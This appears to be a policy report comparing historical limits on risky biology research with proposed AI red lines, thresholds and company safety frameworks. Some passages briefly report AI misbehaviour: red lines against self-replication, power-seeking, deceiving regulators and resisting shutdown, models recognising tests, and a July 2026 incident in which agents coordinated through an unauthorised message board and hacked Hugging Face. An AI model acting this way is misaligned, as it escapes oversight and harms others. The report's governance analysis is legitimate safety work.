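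In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The next month the council, including Vellucci, passed nearly all of the board's proposals. Cambridge banned work that required P4, the strictest level of containment, and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also required safety training and had the universities include laboratory technicians on their committees. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the residents on the board narrowed the question. They declined to discuss the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which they considered beyond their remit.

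The universities disliked the city's rules at first. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. But when biotechnology companies began to look for sites around Boston, several neighbouring communities without rules turned out to be riskier places to invest. Residents of Somerville opposed a laboratory that the firm Genetics Institute wanted to open there, and the firm went first to Boston and then settled in Cambridge. An executive of another company, Biogen, preferred Cambridge because "the battle has been fought" there. Biogen helped the city revive its ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978.

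Scheffler takes this as evidence that strict but stable rules helped the industry. It is hard to say how much the rules attracted companies, because they also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but the rules did not drive them away. By 1982 Vellucci was privately telling the head of the Genetics Institute that the city wanted the company's jobs and taxes.

### Fourteen days

Research on human embryos revived the ethical questions that Asilomar had postponed. After 1978, when the first baby conceived in a laboratory dish was born in England, scientists could study living human embryos, and governments had to decide for how long. In 1979 an American federal ethics board suggested a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, roughly when an embryo has finished implanting in the womb. In 1982 the British government appointed a 16-member committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that included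 doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren.

The Warnock committee reported in 1984 and also chose 14 days. Its main reason was that the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears around the fifteenth day. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so one can argue that no particular individual exists yet. People who believe that human life has full moral worth from conception will not accept this argument, and the committee did not expect to persuade everyone. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The committee wanted a precise limit partly to calm public anxiety, and an inspector can check a limit set in days.

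Parliament took six years to agree to the 14-day limit on embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop the research altogether, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for the research, especially as a way to detect inherited diseases. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it under licence, and the 14-day limit became law, with a regulator to enforce it and criminal penalties for breaking it. Several other countries adopted the same limit.

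The 14-day limit lasted partly because it was clear and enforced. It also barely restricted research, because for decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it began almost at once. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days and asked countries to hold public discussions. In 2024 the British regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament could enact.

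To critics of such limits, this history shows that scientists accepted the limit until it began to restrict their work, then tried to move it. Defenders can reply that the scientists stopped at day 13 and asked for permission before trying to go further.

### The promise of "broad societal consensus"

In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists would not consider altering genes that people pass on to their children unless the medical benefit was clear and safety was completely assured. At the time no one had a good way to do it. That changed after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and in April 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies.

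In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies of science held an international summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference forty years earlier, chaired the organising committee. The summit's closing statement allowed laboratory research to continue but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The statement did not specify which society had to reach this consensus or who would decide that it had been reached.

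The restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Neither condition had been met. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines already forbade such experiments but set no clear penalties.

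Even before the births, official documents had begun to drop the condition of consensus. A 2017 report from the American academies said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and called for continuing public input where the summit had called for consensus. The organisers of the 2018 summit called He's work irresponsible but said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues tried to restore the condition in a *Nature* article, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They proposed a pause of perhaps five years, after which each country could go ahead only if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad consensus among its own people. In 2020 an international commission of scientists called for "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided.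 The third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because safety standards and governance systems were missing. It called public discussion important but did not make consensus a condition.

One reason for dropping the condition is that nobody can say when it has been met. No country agrees completely about anything, and the summit set no percentage, method or deadline. A determined minority could therefore turn the condition into a permanent ban by denying that a consensus exists, or a government could get around it at any time by declaring one.

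The objection is valid up to a point, but a lack of consensus is much easier to recognise than consensus. In 2018 nobody seriously claimed that Chinese society, let alone the world, had agreed to gene-edited children, so He Jiankui's critics could cite the requirement for consensus without defining it. The wording worked well enough as a reason to stop, but it gave no guidance on when to start.

Lander and colleagues left this judgment to national governments, which would have to make it as they do on other divisive questions. They said consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. Britain provided a possible example in February 2015, when the Commons voted 382 to 128 for rules allowing mitochondrial donation, a technique that replaces a small set of faulty genes that mothers pass on. Before the vote, the regulator had commissioned a survey and workshops with members of the public,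 and ministers had published draft rules. Many churches still objected, so one can dispute whether this was consensus, but members of both main parties voted for the change, and it was clear who had decided and on what evidence. A similar test for heritable editing could require, for instance, support among the voters of each large party in a representative survey, followed by a vote in parliament. People would argue about any such test, as they argued about the 14-day limit, but they could tell whether a country had met it.

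### GM Nation?

A government that wants to measure agreement must also decide whom to ask. This choice mattered in 2003, when Britain held a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods after a public outcry, and ministers had to decide whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. An official advisory commission suggested holding a public debate first. The government paid £500,000 for it and gave control to an independent steering board led by law professor Malcolm Grant.

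The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in June and July. Anyone could attend or organise a meeting, and the board counted about 675 meetings, with perhaps 20,000 people attending. About 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. Of these, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 86% were unhappy about the idea of eating GM food, and 93% thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

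All of these people had volunteered, and campaigners had good reason to do so. The steering board had therefore also recruited 77 people who were not active in the debate, in ten groups designed to reflect the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members researched the subject in between. They began less hostile and much less certain than the volunteers. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as help for poor countries, but most of their doubts about the risks grew stronger.

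A team of academics evaluating the debate commissioned a separate survey of about 1,400 people. Just over a third opposed GM food, a much smaller share than in the questionnaires, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. Supporters were a small minority in both. The open meetings had therefore given an exaggerated picture of how strongly people felt, but the opposition was real, and the wider public shared the volunteers' distrust of government and the biotechnology companies. The evidence from the 77 is weaker because there were so few of them and no control group, so nobody can be sure that discussion changed their minds rather than two weeks of newspaper coverage.

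Ministers promised to take the debate into account, but they also had a scientific review, an economic review and the results of large field trials. The trials found that the way farmers managed GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for farmland wildlife than conventional methods, and that GM maize was better. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected a general ban, opposed the beet and the oilseed rape, and approved one variety of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and no commercial planting followed.

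Opponents of GM crops so got most of what they wanted without a ban or any agreement that the crops were too dangerous. The debate probably did little to bring this about, because the decisions on individual crops closely followed the trial results and supermarkets had already closed off much of the market. Scientists who disliked the outcome thought the rules targeted the wrong thing. Berg and Singer had complained in 1995 that regulators demanded more of plants with precise, known genetic changes than of conventionally bred plants with unknown ones. In 2023 Parliament partly accepted this argument and loosened the rules in England for edited plants whose changes could also have come from ordinary breeding.

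### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists tried to stop the creation of mirror bacteria. Unlike the techniques debated in the earlier cases, these bacteria do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every one of these molecules reversed.

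A mirror organism might escape the body's defences, because the immune system relies largely on the shapes of microbes' molecules to recognise them and break them down. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned of serious danger to people, animals, plants and ecosystems, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Under that recommendation, anyone who wants to build one must supply the evidence, whereas the Asilomar participants let most work proceed under precautions.

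Some of the people who raised the alarm about mirror cells had been leading the effort to build them. They included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design and build the cells, as Asimov Press reported in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, one of the researchers who changed course, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could already list the steps needed to make a mirror cell. Because these scientists were giving up their own project, their warning was more believable than one from rivals or outsiders.

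Agreement among specialists seems broad. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" shares the view in the title. The warning has also come early, since Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the first mirror organism ten to thirty years away. But scientists still have to decide at what point to forbid research. Individual mirror molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, but learning to make more of them may also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning these components would deprive patients of possible medicines, while a ban on only the finished organism would come late in the process.

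Scientific recommendations are also not binding. In Think Global Health, some signatories of a later joint statement against mirror life argued that self-restraint has to become durable policy before the technology is feasible, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker afterwards. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions as of June 2026.

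### When agreement held

The restrictions that lasted were easy to check. An inspector can count 14 days or see whether a laboratory has an air lock, and the Cambridge council could find out whether anyone was doing P4 work. No inspector could have checked for broad societal consensus. The people who set the lasting limits knew the limits were somewhat arbitrary, but accepted this in order to have any limit at all.

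Somebody could also punish a breach. American biologists who ignored the NIH rules risked losing their grants, and British ones who ignored the 14-day limit risked prison. The gene-editing summit could only express disapproval, which was enough to deter most scientists but not He Jiankui. From the beginning, the NIH rules did not cover private companies, and in Massachusetts only city ordinances did. AI developers that rely on investors' money are in the same position as those companies, so the threat of losing grants, which made Asilomar effective, would not work on them.

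It mattered at least as much that these restrictions required people to give up little. The 1974 pause lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not stop any research for a generation, and scientists can forgo mirror life today without losing any products. These cases give little evidence of whether people would keep to a restriction that made them give up billions of dollars or a lead over a military rival. The closest test is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which a binding treaty failed to stop.

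Finally, people who disagreed about the principle could often accept a rule that they expected to revisit. At Asilomar, scientists who thought the dangers imaginary could accept strict containment because the statement included a promise to loosen it as knowledge improved, and regulators loosened it within four years. The Cambridge residents who feared the laboratories got a say in the conditions, an annual inspection of Biogen's plant and a committee to complain to. Opponents of embryo research got much less, since they believed the research was wrong even within the 14-day limit. They lost the vote in 1990, but scientists could not go past the limit without returning to Parliament.

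## Which AI systems have been named as too dangerous

A ban on dangerous AI has to define what it covers. Scientists and campaigners published three widely signed attempts at this in 2024 and 2025, and the European Union put a fourth into law. The four overlap less than one might expect, and many of their items would be much harder to check than whether a laboratory has an air lock or an embryo experiment stops at 14 days.

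### Five red lines from Beijing

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 of them signed a joint statement, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part, and none should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about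 whether it could cross the other four lines. Without this last rule, the others would be hard to enforce, because a system could fool the tests that inspectors rely on.

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, and countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules strict enough. The statement did not bind any government, but Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI.

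### The Global Call and its deadline

Campaigners tried to turn this kind of agreement among scientists into one between governments. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, three research and policy groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

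The organisers give examples of red lines but endorse none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, running mass surveillance, or passing a chatbot off as a human. Others concern the systems themselves, such as AI that can replicate itself without authorisation or that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

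A few of these limits already have some official support. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped a group of willing states or the General Assembly would then open the way to a treaty by the end of the year. All 193 UN members met in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But in late September, the organisers were still urging governments, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), to open negotiations.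 Their priority by then was more specific: a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

National leaders came closest to the Call's demand that same week. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). More leaders soon joined, but The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. Those two countries made a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. At the UN Security Council, however, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security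 Council*, 2026).

On November 24, five weeks before the Call's deadline, the UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). That timetable would end almost a year after the Call's deadline. The campaign's main achievement so far is probably a shared agenda. Its organisers report that participants at six workshops in five countries independently raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. These results may not be fully independent, since the participants had come to workshops about red lines.

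### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. It is short enough that people with little else in common could sign it, and more than 71,000 people have. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the first signatories.

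The conditions make the demand a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The public condition closely resembles the "broad societal consensus" that the gene-editing summit required in 2015, and it is just as undefined. The scientific condition is a little easier to picture because publications such as the *International AI Safety Report* already collect expert opinion, but it also sets no threshold for agreement.

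### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four texts with legal force. Article 5, which has applied since February 2, 2025, originally banned eight practices. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first two bans cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The third covers social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated matters or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. The next two cover using AI to predict purely from a personality profile that a person will commit a crime, and using it to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The sixth stops employers and schools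 from using AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The seventh covers systems that infer a person's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from their face or other bodily data. The last restricts police use of live face recognition in public places.

Lawmakers argued most about the ban on live face recognition. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning four practices, including live face recognition with exceptions for the police. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a much longer list and removed the exceptions, which national governments wanted to keep. After three days of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep the exceptions and add many of the practices on Parliament's list. Parliament had also wanted to stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition, but the final ban on that technology covers only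 workplaces and schools.

Police may scan faces live for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

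The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition by police does not cover later searches of recorded footage, which fall under looser rules. In 2025, Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people at prohibited events such as Budapest Pride. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the ban, set out in Article 5, but whether it did depended partly on how soon after filming the police ran the search. The Act also exempts military and national-security systems altogether.

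The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, and the list did not change that year. In May 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, Parliament and the national governments agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They gave companies until December 2026 to comply.

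### Where the lists agree

The table compares the four texts. A "technology" here is a kind of system, a "capability" is something a system can do, a "behaviour" is something it does, and a "use" is something people do with it.

| Item | Beijing red lines | Global Call (examples) | Superintelligence Statement | Article 5 | What the line names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without approval | Yes | Yes | – | – | Capability |
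| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | – | – | Capability |
| Serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | – | – | Capability |
| Misleading designers or regulators | Yes | – | – | – | Capability |
| Seeking power | Yes | – | – | – | Behaviour |
| Resisting or escaping shutdown | – | Yes | – | – | Capability |
| Manipulating people | – | Yes | – | Yes | Use |
| Social scoring | – | Yes | – | Yes | Use |
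| Mass surveillance | – | Yes | – | In part | Use |
| Exploiting or abusing children | – | Yes | – | Yes | Use |
| Nuclear launch decisions | – | Yes | – | – | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | – | Yes | – | – | Use |
| Posing as a human | – | Yes | – | – | Use |
| Predicting crime from personality, reading emotions at work or school, inferring race or religion | – | – | – | Yes | Use |
| Superintelligence | – | – | Yes | – | Technology |

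No item appears in all four texts, and the Beijing list and Article 5 share none. The scientists in Beijing considered what future systems might be able to do, while European lawmakers considered how employers, companies and the police might use systems, most of which already existed, on people. The AI Act also covers dangerous capabilities, but instead of banning them it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Global Call overlaps with both lists because its organisers collected examples from each tradition.

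### What an inspector could check

Bans on particular uses of AI are usually the easiest to enforce. An inspector can find out whether a call centre's software rates workers' moods, and fine the owner, without knowing how the model works. But such a ban takes effect only when somebody already has a system they could misuse. That may be acceptable for emotion recognition, but it is a poor way to prevent an engineered pandemic.

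Investigators can often establish a behaviour from computer logs, but only after it has happened. The Center on International Cooperation describes how the UN's scientific panel on AI reconstructed the OpenAI escape of July 2026, in which a swarm of agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. It is not obvious that this crossed any of the Beijing lines, though few people would call it acceptable. The cyberattack line covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and whether the agents crossed the power-seeking line depends on what counts as "unduly" increasing their power.

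An advantage of naming capabilities is that inspectors can test for them before release. A model that designs a working weapon in a secure test has that capability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks it, because the inspectors may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests. The Beijing signatories tried to address this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who could offer test results, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

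A ban works well when a technology has a visible feature that identifies it, as a nuclear reactor does. Superintelligence has no such feature because it is defined by its performance, which nobody can measure before it is built. A regulator would instead have to forbid something measurable, such as training runs above a certain amount of computing power or systems with warning signs like the six "precursor" traits in the Sanders and Casar bill. Inspectors could check for these, but the rules might stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

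### How likely the experts think disaster is

People who sign a call for a red line show that they fear an outcome, but not how likely they think it is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

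The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. These thresholds are far from equivalent, since a million deaths would cost $6.1 trillion at the $6.1 million per death that American agencies have used, or 61 times the financial threshold.

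The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. When the experts assumed that everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two estimates fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%. The estimates cannot be added together to give an overall chance of catastrophe, because many of the catastrophes would probably happen together or have the same cause.

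The experts also disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. Saeri and colleagues found that they differed most over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got votes from only 26.8% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random.

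The probabilities may be too high, because some participants had nominated themselves and people who specialise in a danger tend to rate it as more likely than skilled general forecasters do. The experts were not asked which measures would work, so their answers do not amount to support for any ban.

The lists of red lines omit several of the ranked risks. Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication appear on two of the lists, but none covers the centralisation of power in a few companies or states. They also leave out unemployment and environmental harm, which the experts still gave a chance of catastrophe above 10% after precautions. Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, alongside misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). It is hard to ban something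 that builds up through thousands of legal business decisions, so taxes, competition law or labour protections might do more about it.

### Vague words, useful abilities and impossible proof

Critics often complain that the lists are vague. Futurism called a later IDAIS statement clear about what governments should do but relatively vague about the risks. The organisers of the Global Call can reply that diplomacy normally starts with general wording, and that negotiators and technical bodies define the terms precisely later. Article 5 developed in roughly this way, starting as a broad legal text and gaining long guidelines afterwards. But vague wording also makes agreement look closer than it is. Two governments can both oppose AI that "substantially" helps weapon designers but disagree about which models do.

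The Global Call's organisers point to arms treaties as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. Two of their examples suggest that the success of such treaties depends heavily on checking compliance. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, while the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

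Others fear that red lines would stop useful work. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress. That is true, but it does not address abilities that are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. The Global Call's example of a cyber red line covers AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under that wording, an unchanged model could become forbidden because defenders had slowed down.

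Narrow bans on uses largely avoid the problem. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that all countries could agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which would not restrict medical research. But such a ban would do little to prevent loss of control, and terrorists would ignore it.

The Superintelligence Statement's scientific condition may be impossible to meet, because nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, which the ban would forbid. Its supporters can answer that engineers routinely judge designs before construction, using theory, components and smaller models. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted part of this burden of proof when he told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. But AI models, unlike reactors, sometimes acquire new abilities when their designers make them larger,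 which weakens the comparison with engineering. If scientists could never be confident enough, the moratorium would become permanent. Opponents regard that as a flaw in the condition, but many people who want a ban would regard the lack of confidence as a good reason not to build a superintelligence.

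## Risk thresholds for AI and the numbers the public gives

If scientists must be confident in an AI system before anyone builds it, someone has to decide how confident is enough. People might disagree, for example, about whether a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable. Companies and regulators have mostly avoided choosing a figure by setting limits on things that are easier to measure than risk.

### Compute, capability and risk

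Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations chips perform to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must test it, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold ten times higher. Developers can predict compute before training starts, so regulators know early which models to look at. But compute is a poor guide to danger, since a small model trained on virus genomes could do more harm than a large one trained on novels. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators use compute only as a first filter.

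A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is unusually precise. It is reached when progress equal to a model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. Even a precise threshold leaves out part of the risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and ignored how likely this was, which can make a threshold needlessly strict.

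A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a regulator could require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. Regulators could then hold hacking and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that had committed to a number also could not decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

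Nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers. A company that must keep risk below a threshold also has a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggested asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make it harder for anyone to skew the overall estimate.

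They concluded that risk thresholds should mainly help people set capability thresholds. For example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts draw up a risk model, which maps the steps from the AI's abilities to the deaths. They estimate that ten people a year would seriously attempt an attack with the AI's help. The AI may therefore raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000, because ten such chances add up to about 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts think the AI gives that much help.

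If safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts, the regulator can allow an AI system to give ten times as much help. But if 100 people try instead of the expected ten, a system that passes the test carries ten times the permitted risk, and testing the system would not reveal the mistake. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

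Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrowed the nuclear engineers' method of breaking a small probability into parts. They complained that existing AI assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most formal standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and deal with systems built for narrow tasks.

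### What companies promised in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or how they deployed it, so a company could keep the promise without naming a probability.

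More companies signed later, and by the end of 2025 twelve had published safety frameworks, while six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 10% for barely mentioning a practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

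The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The companies did especially badly at stating a risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Meta scored 22% on this, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Some companies said what they considered a disaster. xAI set the level at more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI set it at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but neither company stated how likely such a disaster would have to be before it stopped, and no other company combined the two either. The companies' frameworks also scored almost nothing for seeking outside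 guidance, including the public's views, on how much risk to accept.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since a company that copied the best practice of all its rivals would still get only 54%. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating project gave Meta 5% overall, while SaferAI gave it 21%. These are good reasons to distrust the ranking, but they matter less for the missing probabilities, because anyone can check the frameworks for them.

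Competition weakened some of the promises. Under its framework at the time, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies take competitors' future systems into account in this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

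Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the original idea, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that forbidding companies to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections existed was meant to make them hurry to build those protections. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reported that in practice Anthropic found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, also provides for published Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its board, has been able to request such a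 review and approve the reviewers.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, welcomed the rewrite's added transparency and thought it better to admit constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. Risk Reports bring the company closer to estimating risk itself, but an estimate can stop a project only if somebody has decided beforehand how much risk is too much.

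Governments have begun to give these frameworks legal weight. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company had violated a framework that promises only to keep risk "acceptable".

### What 933 Australians wanted

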